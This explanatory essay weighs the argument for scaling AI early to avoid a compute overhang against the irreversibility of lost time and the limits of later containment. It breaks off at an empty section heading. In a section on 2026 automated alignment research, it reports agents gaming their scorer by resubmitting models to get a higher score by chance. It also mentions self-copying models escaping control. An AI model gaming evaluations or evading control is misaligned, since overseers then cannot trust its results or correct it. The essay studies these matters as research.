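# The irreversibility argument against scaling AI early to avoid a compute overhang

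## What is a compute overhang, and what is traded against it?

A compute overhang is existing computing power that nobody has yet used for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) it could support, but that someone could quickly put to that use. Some developers and researchers think companies should train larger systems as soon as they have the chips, because a delay would let unused computing power accumulate and then go into AI all at once. Critics reply that building early uses up time that nobody can get back, and that governments could still deal with an accumulation of chips later if one occurred.

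*Compute* is the computing power used to train and run AI, including the chips, data centres and electricity. During training, a model learns its abilities from data. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Running one copy of the finished model takes far less compute than training it, so a company that has just finished a large training run has enough chips to run a great many copies. *Scaling* means training with more compute. *Algorithmic progress* means better methods, which reduce the compute needed for a given ability.

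A *timeline* is the time left before AI reaches a stated level, often artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI describes as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability at research to far beyond it. A slow takeoff lasts years, and a fast one lasts weeks or months. Timelines and takeoff speed can vary separately. AGI could arrive in three years and then take a decade to improve much further, or it could arrive in thirty years and be far beyond human ability within months. Both matter to people who worry about *alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend, because researchers have not solved it and need time to work on it.

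### Three meanings of "overhang"

Writers on AI have used the term loosely. In March 2023, Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes on AI strategy, complained in *Taboo “compute overhang”* that it had no agreed definition. He had asked friends what it meant, and their most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. He thought this concept useless because, with good enough methods, human-level AI would need very little hardware.

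In the sense that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made familiar in 2014, a compute overhang is a supply of chips already available when a new method arrives. *Why we need friendly AI* (2014), which he wrote with Luke Muehlhauser, describes a case in which computing power keeps doubling while the algorithms for general intelligence prove extremely hard to find. By the time somebody finds them, cheap hardware is widespread. People could copy the new AI across it until AIs outnumbered humans, and each copy might think thousands or millions of times faster than a person. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes the opposite case, in which the software arrives before the hardware to run it has become cheap.

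Better methods can get much more out of the same machines. The reference page *Computing Overhang* on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate has taken place, gives an example from ordinary software. Between 1988 and 2003, computers became 43 million times faster at solving a benchmark problem in production planning. Hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms for about 43,000. That gain took fifteen years, however, so the example is better evidence of how large an algorithmic gain can be than of how sudden.

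Since 2023, most of the argument has been about training runs that a pause keeps smaller than companies could afford. A *pause* is a halt to the training of more capable systems, with existing ones still in use. The usual proposal is to set a *training threshold*, an amount of compute above which a government bans a run or requires a license for it. While the threshold is in place, chips keep improving and companies may keep getting richer. Under Stein-Perlman's preferred definition, which fits this case, there is an overhang to the extent that companies could quickly scale up their largest training runs.

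Suppose companies triple the compute in their largest training run every year, and a government then holds them at 10²⁶ FLOP for two years. By the end, they could afford a run of 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang* (AI Impacts, September 2023) describes two simple models of what happens when the limit ends. In one, companies jump to where they would have been anyway, so the next run is nine times the size of the last and the intermediate sizes are skipped. In the other, growth resumes at its old rate, so the following year's run is 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and everything afterwards arrives two years late. Stein-Perlman expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two but did not know where. A commenter suggested that companies short of compute might look harder for efficient methods. If some of those methods also worked at larger scale, the systems trained after the limit could be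 more capable than they would have been without it.

"Overhang" also describes the gap between the first advanced system, which will probably be costly and crude, and its cheaper successors. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's March post called this a "post-AGI" overhang and measured it by how much more intelligence a better design could get from the same compute. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the gap is wide. In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a human uses about as much as a large light bulb. An AI that at first needed a sizeable share of the world's computers might find algorithms and chip designs that let a thousand faster AIs run soon afterwards. That would be an *intelligence explosion*,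 very rapid progress that occurs when AI systems do the research to build better AI systems.

A limit on training directly causes the held-back runs. Idle chips can accumulate without any policy whenever methods lag behind hardware. The gap between the first system and its successors will exist at any pace of development, though its size may depend on the pace.

### The case for scaling early

In February 2023 OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay by its chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman sorted possible futures by whether AGI comes soon or late and whether takeoff is then slow or fast. He wrote that many at the company thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". Shorter timelines seemed to them easier to coordinate around and more likely to bring a slow takeoff, because less of an overhang would have built up. A slow takeoff, in their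 view, would leave more time to work out safety by experiment and to adapt.

That is one sentence's worth of argument in the essay, and it leaves out some of the steps. In full they run roughly as follows:

1. Companies train on new compute as it arrives.
2. The most capable systems therefore use most of the compute that anyone could give them, and little stands unused.
3. When AGI comes, further progress has to wait for new chips and data centres, so takeoff is slower.
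4. During a slow takeoff people meet a series of slightly stronger systems, and have time to find and correct errors in each before the next.

In the Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's “Planning For AGI And Beyond”*, Scott Alexander guessed at a different route to the third step. In his version, early research uses up the easy improvements in algorithms, which leaves compute scarce. Compute grows slowly because a company that has just spent $100 million on computers needs time to raise $1 billion for the next set, and people would notice the growth. If researchers had instead left the easy improvements undiscovered, an AI somewhat smarter than humans could find them itself and become vastly smarter without anyone noticing.

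Going fast makes sense as a safety measure only if going slowly creates more danger later, so the case for speed depends mostly on the overhang argument. Altman's other reasons support going gradually. OpenAI wanted to release weaker systems first, learn from their use and give institutions time to respond. Alexander objected that anyone who wanted only this would release one system, wait until society had adapted to it and researchers had learned what they could, and then release another.

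A longer defence, *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, gives reasons to expect that it does. The overhang is plausibly lower now than it will be later, and a new chip technology or a sudden influx of capital might cause a jump in the supply of compute. A moratorium on large training runs would add to the overhang directly. The defence also relies on the claim that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it.

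In the same essay, Altman allowed that the most advanced developers might at some point have to agree to slow the growth of compute for new models. OpenAI's emphasis had moved further toward restraint by September 2026, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the company would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" in a post titled "An Alien Mind", which Fortune (2026) attributed to him. Yudkowsky and Soares call the 2023 argument an excuse, and say Altman showed it to be hollow when he rushed to build far more computing hardware. Their charge is more about his sincerity than about the argument's four steps, although a larger stock of chips does leave more hardware to run a better method on once somebody finds one.

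### The reply, premise by premise

Critics speak of "burning timeline". Alexander illustrated the phrase with the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users had moved their expected date for superintelligence from about 2043 to 2031. If they were right, alignment researchers had gone from twenty years of working time to eight (he suspected that the forecasters had overreacted). The reply to early scaling builds on that loss:

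1. Scaling early shortens the timeline.
2. Nobody can recover the time lost in this way.
3. An overhang is a future problem, and a conditional one: it does harm only if certain things happen.
4. If it does arise, people can contain it then, by monitoring chips, capping training runs or raising the caps in steps.
5. So developers should not accept the certain loss in order to avoid the conditional one.

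Parts of this argument appeared before anyone combined them. Conjecture, an AI safety company, published *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) in the same month as Altman's essay. It was responding to the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah, who had both raised overhangs as a downside of slowing down. Conjecture argued that closing an overhang simply means discovering capabilities sooner, and that anyone who proposes doing so needs an overwhelming case. Conjecture did not claim in the post that an overhang could be contained later.

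Lukas Gloor appears to have made the earliest explicit statement of the asymmetry in May 2023, in *Why I’m in favor of immediate action in compute governance*. (*Compute governance* means rules and checks that act on AI through chips and data centres.) He wrote that slowing too late is "irrecoverably bad", whereas slowing too early "might still be fine". He reasoned that if transformative AI, roughly AI powerful enough to remake the world, is more than a decade away, people who evade the restrictions in the meantime cannot yet do catastrophic damage with what they build. He also suggested that a limit might loosen over time, with a commission of experts authorising larger runs that it judged safe and important, and the legal ceiling moving. This is *staged scaling*, in which the permitted size of systems rises in steps that depend on evidence of safety. The fourth premise goes somewhat further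 than Gloor, who compared errors of timing and did not claim outright that people could contain an overhang once it existed.

Few people deny that early scaling shortens the timeline, and Altman's essay recommends a short one. People disagree about how much any single contribution matters. In a passage quoted by Conjecture, Christiano thought that others would increasingly have done the work in question anyway.

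The claim that lost time is gone for good is more disputed. Christiano's view was that holding back makes for "faster and more abrupt change later", which implies that scaling early recovers some of the lost time by making progress slower near the end. Alexander accepted that such a trade could make sense in principle. It would require that losing time now really does gain time later, that a little time later is worth a lot of time now, and that every company and government behaves well when the moment comes. He doubted all three, partly because rivals had caught up with each of OpenAI's leads within months.

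Whether an overhang is a future, conditional problem depends largely on which overhang one means. Gloor distinguished a "ramp-up" phase, in which companies can still increase their spending on training by large factors, from a later phase in which training runs already cost as much as the leading company is willing to pay. An overhang already exists during the ramp-up. Scaling faster then mostly brings AGI sooner and hardly changes the takeoff, so the argument for early scaling works only if AGI arrives after the ramp-up ends.

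Supporters of early scaling say that a pause would automatically create an overhang. *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a 2024 LessWrong post by RobertM, argued that a pause would also cut investment in chips, research and staff, leaving companies with fewer resources to catch up afterward. Several commenters were unpersuaded because they thought the only realistic pause was a cap on the largest training runs, under which hardware and algorithms would improve almost as before. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts took a middle position in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, arguing that not pausing might be better if catch-up growth were certain, but that nobody knows that it is.

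Early scaling also may not remove overhangs at all. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* argues that one kind of overhang can be shrunk only by enlarging another, because takeoff begins at a fixed level of capability. Suppose AGI requires a fixed quantity K = C × E, where C is the system's physical compute and E is the efficiency of its algorithms. If a company reaches K early by spending heavily, C is large and E is small, so few chips stand idle but the new AGI has a lot of room to improve its algorithms. If it reaches K later with better algorithms, more chips stand idle but there is less room for algorithmic improvement. The paper concludes that short timelines can coincide with gentler takeoffs, but that shortening timelines by investing more will probably make takeoff faster.

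Doubts about containment concern enforcement and how a limit ends. A limit that rises gradually leaves little to rebound from, but one that collapses, or that some companies evade, produces the jump that supporters of early scaling fear. Alexander, summarising the 2023 debate in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, noted that the companies most likely to obey a pause are the ones that care most about safety, so weak enforcement would handicap only them. Gloor conceded that compute might be hard to restrict and monitor, but thought that trying was unlikely to make matters worse. The effect of a limit also depends on the kind of overhang. A cap on training runs clearly controls the runs it holds back, but it has much less control over an efficient successor that can run on chips already in use.

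The conclusion does not follow from the other premises alone, because people often accept a certain loss to avoid an uncertain one, as they do when they buy fire insurance. Let L be the harm from the lost time, p the chance that an overhang arises, q the chance that containment fails, and H the harm from the resulting fast takeoff. If early scaling prevented the overhang entirely, it would be justified when L is less than p × q × H. If it prevented only part of the overhang, the largest L it could justify would shrink in proportion. Altman's side needs L to be small, because some of the lost time is recovered, and q to be large, while Gloor's side needs nearly the reverse.

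## Why is time given up now said to be unrecoverable?

L, the harm from lost time, depends on how much of that time people could recover. Early scaling uses up time only in the sense that dangerous systems arrive sooner. If AGI would have come in 2036 and early scaling brings it in 2033, alignment researchers have three fewer years to work before it exists. A three-year pause in 2033 could in principle restore those years. The loss is therefore permanent only if people can't undo what moved the date forward and don't slow down later.

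### What people can take back

Nobody can withdraw a research method once it is public. Trained models are almost as hard to take back, because a model is stored as a file of numbers, its *weights*, which is easy to copy. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte. A company can delete a model, but *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains why it could hardly prove to a rival government that no copy remained. Ordinary training leaves many saved versions across many chips, and the developer may want to keep one. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs), while a single copy runs on a few. A government that failed to stop the training would then have to monitor much smaller groups of GPUs.

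Chips are physical objects, so a government can buy them back, seize them or have them moved into a monitored data centre if it knows where they are and has power over whoever holds them. Smuggled chips may have no sales records to trace. Most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, which makes chips easier to find and control now than they would be after years of wider sales.

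Policies and company decisions are the easiest to reverse. A government can lift a cap on training, and a company can restart a run it has cancelled. This is why Gloor thought it better to slow too early than too late. But lifting a cap doesn't restore the earlier situation exactly, because any chips that piled up under it remain.

### Fifteen ways to lose the option of restraint

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks whether governments could still stop AI development if they later judged it too dangerous to continue. He leaves open whether they should stop it today.

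Barnett assumes that states ban training runs above a compute threshold and gather all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, where hardware checks show whether anyone is using the chips for a banned run. States also track chip production so that new chips go only to those sites, restrict research that would make the threshold ineffective, and let one another verify all of this. People could go on using existing models, because he assumes that none is yet "catastrophically dangerous". He defines that phrase broadly to include any system that could cause a catastrophe directly, could substantially help to build a system that would, or could be modified to do either.

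He then lists fifteen developments that would make these controls costlier or unworkable, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Area | Development | Reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Governments cannot track existing chips | Difficult |
| Hardware | Governments cannot track new chip production | Difficult |
| Hardware | Someone defeats the monitoring of chips | Reversible |
| Threshold | Developers learn to train across many small, separate clusters | Difficult |
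| Threshold | Algorithmic progress continues | Almost impossible |
| Threshold | New kinds of AI appear, or models gain ability by running for longer | Almost impossible |
| Threshold | Restrictions on research fail | Difficult |
| Models | Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible |
| Models | The weights of such a model are published or stolen | Almost impossible |
| Models | A model that can run and copy itself without people gets loose | Almost impossible |
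| Politics | Society comes to depend on AI, or the public supports more of it | Difficult |
| Politics | AI companies gain political influence | Reversible |
| Politics | States refuse international verification | Reversible |
| Politics | Nobody deters or punishes violations | Reversible |
| Politics | Power shifts between states, or the United States and China go to war | Difficult |

All five of the "almost impossible" entries concern knowledge or software. Barnett cites estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A system that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 3 × 10²⁵ a year from now at the slow end, and less than 2 × 10²⁴ at the fast end. A government can lower its compute threshold to match, but it must then watch more and smaller clusters. If one consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train a dangerous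 model, controls on compute would probably have failed altogether.

He cites a RAND report on ways to stop a dangerous model that spreads by itself, some as extreme as shutting down the internet or setting off electromagnetic pulses at high altitude. Even those might not work, since some data centres have shielding.

The four entries labelled "reversible" are less reassuring than they sound. If states stopped trusting the monitoring of chips, they could switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, but everyone would lose the use of the AI running on them. States that refuse inspection might change their minds, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they accepted intrusive inspection of nuclear sites under the START treaties. But Barnett also charts which developments can directly cause others, and eight of the fifteen can lead directly to someone training a catastrophically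 dangerous model. Two of those eight, defeated monitoring and refused verification, are ones he calls reversible. People could correct either failure and still be unable to get rid of a model trained in the meantime.

Barnett's rating for existing chips matters most to the argument about overhangs. The reply to early scaling assumes that people can contain an overhang when it arises, and they cannot contain chips they cannot find. Barnett rates losing track of chips as "difficult" to reverse, and he writes more strongly in the text that widespread proliferation "might be effectively irreversible". Chips in hidden facilities would be easier to recover, given a great deal of political support. He adds that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, and that they may refuse to let anyone count the ones in military data centres. Tracking new production looks easier to him,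 because a handful of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips. On this account, an overhang is manageable if governments start tracking chips before they need to, but may not be if they wait.

He also doesn't think anyone will know when it has become too late. Nobody can say how many untracked chips would be too many, or predict before training what a model will be able to do. He therefore recommends acting early on measures short of a halt, such as tracking chips and developing ways to monitor them.

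The ratings are one researcher's judgements, with no probabilities attached, and some are debatable. For example, the researcher rates the influence of AI companies as reversible, but also predicts that they will grow richer and use their own systems to sway the public. The ratings for models and methods are better supported, since they rest mainly on how easily people copy information. But methods would also improve under a cap on training runs, so only those that early scaling brings forward count against it.

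### Is a month during takeoff worth more?

Even if nobody can push the date of AGI back, losing time before it might be worthwhile. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, the 2023 defence of OpenAI's position, contains the best argument for this. Hadshar and Lieberum made the case as strongly as they could without fully believing it. They accept that early scaling leaves less time before AGI, but argue that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it.

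Safety researchers can do more during a slow takeoff because they can run experiments on very powerful systems, whose behavior they can only guess at beforehand. They can also use each generation of models to help align the next. Hadshar and Lieberum make a similar argument about regulators, who usually respond to events and so get more done once powerful systems exist, and about the public, which adapts by using the technology. One commenter thought a month of takeoff was worth ten earlier months for alignment research. He wrote that experience with real models had already shown some early assumptions to be wrong, and that the field had seemed stuck before GPT-3.5.

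The argument separates the quantity of time from its quality, and a little algebra shows what it needs. Suppose early scaling removes *a* months from the period before takeoff and adds *b* months to takeoff itself, and that one month of takeoff is worth *v* earlier months. The trade pays if

v × b > a.

In the example above, early scaling gives up 36 months. If takeoff then lasts eighteen months instead of twelve, the six extra months compensate only if each is worth more than six of the earlier ones. The commenter's figure of ten would be enough. Another commenter's guess was more favorable to early scaling: a pause gains six months now and loses three later, so scaling early is worthwhile if a later month is worth more than two earlier ones (*v* > 2). Neither commenter offered evidence for his number.

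If *b* is zero, no value of *v* is large enough. The argument emphasizes how useful capable models are to researchers, but capable models would arrive on the slower path too, and researchers there would also get a takeoff in which to study them. Early scaling brings the models sooner, but it doesn't by itself give anyone longer with them before the next generation arrives. Hadshar and Lieberum agree that a late AGI would be better than an early one if takeoff were equally slow, so their case depends on early scaling making takeoff longer.

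That part also has the least support. A third commenter objected that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology and that companies cannot choose it. The backfire model described earlier implies that shortening timelines through heavier investment probably makes takeoff faster. If so, *b* is negative for that route, and researchers lose time both before and during takeoff.

### What automated researchers achieved in 2026

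When that post appeared, nobody could measure how much capable models would speed up alignment research. By 2026 people could begin to measure it, because models were doing some of the research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents a single well-specified problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and found that the agents did better than human researchers.

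In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried the approach on ten kinds of misbehaviour. These were sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief), deception, power seeking, reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the measure of success), hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, hiding uncertainty, giving in to "jailbreaks" (harmful requests in disguise) and obeying instructions hidden in the data a model is processing.

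For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, then wrote up a new training method. Once a monitoring model had approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about half an hour on one GPU. A separate program scored the outcome on three to five public benchmarks by the share of the possible improvement that the training had achieved:

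(score − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score).

A model that rose from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, would have closed half the gap. The program combined the benchmark results using a geometric mean, so a method had to improve on every benchmark to score above zero overall. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the program disqualified methods that clearly worsened the small model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

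The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. For all ten failures, the top method also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 people who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the failures. These researchers submitted thirty ideas covering seven failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after searching for 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and a human researcher $150. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference to their performance.

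The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans had one attempt and could not revise it, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Some of the published figures also overstate the agents' advantage. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, but the 20% is an average over six people's proposals. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

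One further experiment more closely resembles a takeoff, in which each generation of models would help to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received only part of Anthropic's alignment training. It closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The result is impressive, but Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker than the model it was improving (156 against 158 on a general index of capability), and the 65% covers only the ten failures in the study.

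These results support Hadshar and Lieberum's claim that capable models make a month of research more productive. But the work took place before any takeoff, so the months that early scaling gives up have become more valuable too. If agents can already get through a hundred experiments in two days, losing a month in 2026 means losing more research than losing one in 2023 did. How much more productive a month of takeoff would be depends on how much later models improve on current agents.

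Automated researchers may contribute less on the problems that matter most. The ten failures that Chen and colleagues studied all had public benchmarks, so a program could check whether a fix had worked. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) is about research where no such test exists and human approval doesn't show that a result is correct. Automated researchers could then make systematic errors that nobody notices, and a company might deploy a misaligned system because it relied on their results. Chen and colleagues say that their findings may not carry over to such research. They first published their study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, then dropped "reliably" from the title and added "well-characterized".

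Even on measurable problems, the agents needed monitoring. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), though none of the methods they reported came from cheating. In most cases, an agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. The cheating was usually visible in the agents' written reasoning, but Anthropic warns that this might not be true of future models.

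Faster alignment research also helps less if everything else speeds up. Anthropic (2026) noted in *Automated Alignment Researchers* that its models were already contributing to the development of their successors, and asked whether alignment could keep up. Suppose AI makes alignment research ten times faster and capability research twenty times faster. Alignment researchers would get more done each month, but only half as much as they do now before each new level of capability. Chen and colleagues think this kind of imbalance is possible. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train. But some failures may appear only after a model has worked by itself for days, and there is no obvious substitute for calendar time in studying them. A team that needs a week for each test can run about fifty a year one after another, however skilled its researchers are.

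### How lost months could come back

Better tools make extra months more valuable but don't provide more of them. Automated research is central to the hopes for alignment of Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. He still writes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that even if AIs do nearly all of the work, "it still matters how much time they have".

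The lost years might be recovered without a deliberate slowdown if early scaling leaves less idle compute for the first AGI to use, making takeoff slower. Otherwise, someone has to slow down on purpose. A three-year halt in 2033 would recover all the time lost in the example, and researchers would have far better models to work with than they had in 2026. This is the most attractive form of the case for early scaling. But the recovered time comes from the halt, and people who had taken the slower path could have halted at the same level of capability three years later.

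Early scaling is the better choice only if a slowdown is easier to arrange in 2033 than in 2036. Hadshar and Lieberum gave some reasons to expect that. In 2023 there were only a handful of leading developers, all Western and most openly worried about the risks, and waiting might add less cautious competitors. Part of that reasoning is now out of date. Barnett, writing three years later, treats the United States and China as the main powers in AI development, so even an early slowdown would probably need an agreement between rivals.

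A company far enough ahead of its rivals could pause on its own, work on safety and start again before they caught up. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead". The pause can last only as long as the lead, which may be short when everyone is racing.

A longer slowdown would require the political will to impose collective limits, as well as the controls that Barnett describes. Those controls work only if governments can find the chips, better methods have not yet undercut the threshold, and no dangerous model is already in circulation. If early scaling spreads chips and brings better methods forward, it makes the later slowdown harder to carry out and the lost months harder to recover.

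## How large could an overhang grow, and how fast would it be used?

The difficulty of managing any later slowdown would depend on how many chips had built up by then and how quickly companies could use them to train or run more capable AI.

### A three-year pause, worked through

In his article for AI Impacts, Stein-Perlman says that a limit on training causes a burst of progress later only if it ends suddenly or companies evade it, and only if companies can then catch up to where they would have been without it. A limit could end suddenly if it expired, a court struck it down, or a rival country's progress alarmed the government into lifting it.

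In Stein-Perlman's catch-up model, companies return to the old trend as soon as a cap ends, while in his resume model they grow from the cap at the old rate. Suppose the largest run companies can afford is 10²⁶ FLOP and doubles every six months, and a government caps runs at that size for three years. After six doublings, companies could afford a run 64 times larger, or 6.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The table gives the largest run after the cap ends, as a multiple of the cap. Stein-Perlman expects the truth to lie between his models, so the table includes an illustrative middle case in which companies scale up twice as fast as before until they reach the old trend.

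| Months after the cap ends | Catch-up | Middle case | Resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 128 | 4 | 2 |
| 12 | 256 | 16 | 4 |
| 18 | 512 | 64 | 8 |
| 36 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 64 |

In the catch-up model, companies make all six doublings, from 1 to 64, in a single step, and researchers have no time to learn from the sizes in between. In the resume model, progress is never faster than it was before the pause, and every later system arrives three years late. In the middle case, companies make the same six doublings in eighteen months instead of three years.

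Doubling every six months, or growing fourfold a year, is a plausible if slightly slow rate for training runs. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. At that rate, a three-year pause would leave a 125-fold overhang. But training runs have been growing faster than the supply of chips, and they can keep doing so only while companies devote more of their chips, or more time, to each run. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the largest runs grew no faster than that, the overhang after three years would be about 16-fold.

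Some people expect a far larger jump. A commenter on RobertM's post against the overhang argument estimated a jump of about 32,000-fold after a three-year pause, by multiplying 64 for three generations of graphics chips, another 64 for better algorithms and 8 for bigger budgets. Hardware and budgets alone give a 512-fold increase, well above the 125-fold that the trend in training runs would give. The commenter also assumed three generations of chips in three years, although Nvidia has released its top gaming cards about two years apart. And a cap on compute would still let companies use better algorithms in the runs it allows, so most of those gains would arrive during the pause. They don't belong in the jump at the end unless the government has banned all progress in capabilities.

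Chips can also be used to run more copies of a model. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's article guessed that GPT-4 took about 10,000 GPUs to train but takes only about eight to run, and added that a model three times as large takes nine times as much compute to train but only three times as much to run. By that rule, 64 times the training compute is enough to train a model eight times as large, which needs 64 GPUs to run. A company with 640,000 GPUs could then run 10,000 copies of its new model, while 10,000 GPUs could run 1,250 copies of GPT-4. If the cap stayed in place, the same company could run 80,000 copies of the old model. Neither of Stein-Perlman's models covers this use of the chips, because the company would not need to train anything first.

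Which model is right also matters to a company that pauses alone. If catching up is easy, the company can regain its lead once it restarts, but if growth merely resumes, a one-year pause leaves it a year behind where it would have been. People who oppose a pause both because it would create an overhang and because careful companies would lose their lead are therefore relying on assumptions that are in tension. A cap on all companies is different because weaker ones can keep growing until they reach it, so several may be level with the leader when it is lifted.

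### What would slow companies down, and what would speed them up

Companies learn how to do large training runs by doing slightly smaller ones. Stein-Perlman thinks a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better if the company had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier, though he doesn't know by how much. Better models also help companies make further progress, because they bring in revenue and investors, attract staff, help with research and generate data, including records of how people use them. A company that had spent three years under a cap would have missed some of this, so Stein-Perlman considers full catch-up less realistic than it first appears.

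New computing power also takes a long time to build. A new chip factory takes two to three years, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck*, and finished chips still need a building with power and cooling. Microsoft's suppliers had trouble with all of these in 2026. Satellite photographs from October showed one Texas data centre without its cooling systems or backup generators, according to a Business Insider investigation described in ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026). In New Jersey, a developer failed to get permits for its chosen generators, then faced more delays when it switched to fuel cells.

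These delays matter less for chips that are already running. Under a cap, companies would probably use most of their new chips to serve customers with existing models, in data centres that already had power. They could move those chips to a training run fairly quickly, though they would lose revenue by doing so. The chips might be spread across several sites, and large runs are easier on a single site, but the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Companies can also rent chips. SpaceX leases them to Anthropic and Google on contracts that allow cancellation at 90 days' notice.

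The boom after ChatGPT gives some idea of how fast a backlog gets used. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes the world before November 2022 as full of untapped potential. Factories were making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to AI designs. Huge amounts of text already existed in digital form. Yet even with companies rushing to buy, the quarterly supply of new AI computing power grew only about sixfold in 2023. At that rate, a 64-fold increase takes a little over two years. But manufacturers had to make and install those chips, a delay that an overhang of working chips would remove.

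Methods discovered during a pause could shorten the catch-up. Stein-Perlman doubted that a cap would produce many more of them. He found it hard to see why a cap would lead companies to discover efficient methods that they could have looked for anyway, and he noted that some improvements appear, or become worthwhile, only at larger scales. The commenter who disagreed with him thought companies preferred small, reliable gains to risky searches for large ones, but neither had evidence from inside a company.

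AI that does research could matter more than either. It could plan experiments, write the code for larger runs and look for better algorithms, which would reduce the need for the staff and experience a company had lost by pausing. More chips would speed this up, though probably less than proportionally. When Stein-Perlman wrote in 2023, the feedback loops he described ran mainly through people and money. By 2026 AI agents were doing useful research on well-defined problems, so a company coming out of a pause would have help that no company had in 2023.

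### Have other technologies had overhangs?

In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, Heninger searched for precedents in several hundred graphs. They came from the Performance Curve Database, which has 135 entries, mostly on costs and production, and from 21 case studies of technological progress that AI Impacts had compiled. He looked for a clear trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the trend. When he found this pattern, he checked whether something outside the technology had caused the pause and whether better inputs had driven the recovery. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later legalised.

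The closest match to an overhang was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the war diverted industry to other work, and did not properly resume until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not get them easily until after 1958. Once someone put one in a car, the record rose very fast for two years, then stalled again without quite returning to the old trend.

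Progress in optical cables looks more like an overhang, but it paused for a different reason. The next generation needed three design changes at once, while most earlier generations had needed one. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts, as new designs replaced ones that had reached their limits. Heninger couldn't find usable prices for alcohol, which the United States banned from 1920 to 1933, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

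Heninger concluded that overhangs are uncommon and gave three reasons. Governments rarely remove a ban completely. After a temporary ban on recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, for example, scientists went back to work under strict guidelines. A ban also drives away investors and staff, who may expect another one. And it reduces demand for the input, so the input improves more slowly. Heninger added that even nuclear power enthusiasts expect deregulation to make reactors about ten times cheaper, whereas reactors would be a million times cheaper if the cost trend of the 1960s had continued to the present.

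Heninger's search is better evidence about how bans end than about what happens after one is fully lifted. Very few technologies have had a long pause imposed from outside, steady improvement in the main input and then a full release. Finding no catch-up growth in a large database means little if it contains hardly any such cases, and he doesn't say how many it contains. LessWrong readers discussed the US navy between the world wars as another possible example, but a navy's size depends on how threatened the country feels as well as on its shipyards.

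AI also differs from the examples in ways that make catching up easier. A company can put 64 times as many chips into a training run, even if some of the extra compute is wasted, but nobody can make a car 64 times as powerful by adding 64 engines. AI systems could also help design their successors, which fast cars can't do. AI companies would have far more money than racing teams, which spent at most tens of millions of dollars on a record, and much stronger reasons to move quickly.

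An overhang is also less likely for AI than for fast cars because AI companies are among the largest customers for GPUs, so a pause in AI could slow chip development. Fast cars accounted for almost none of the demand for jet engines, so a pause in record attempts did not affect engine development. Heninger still thought an AI overhang was plausible, but not the default outcome of a temporary pause.

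### Two attacks on the argument

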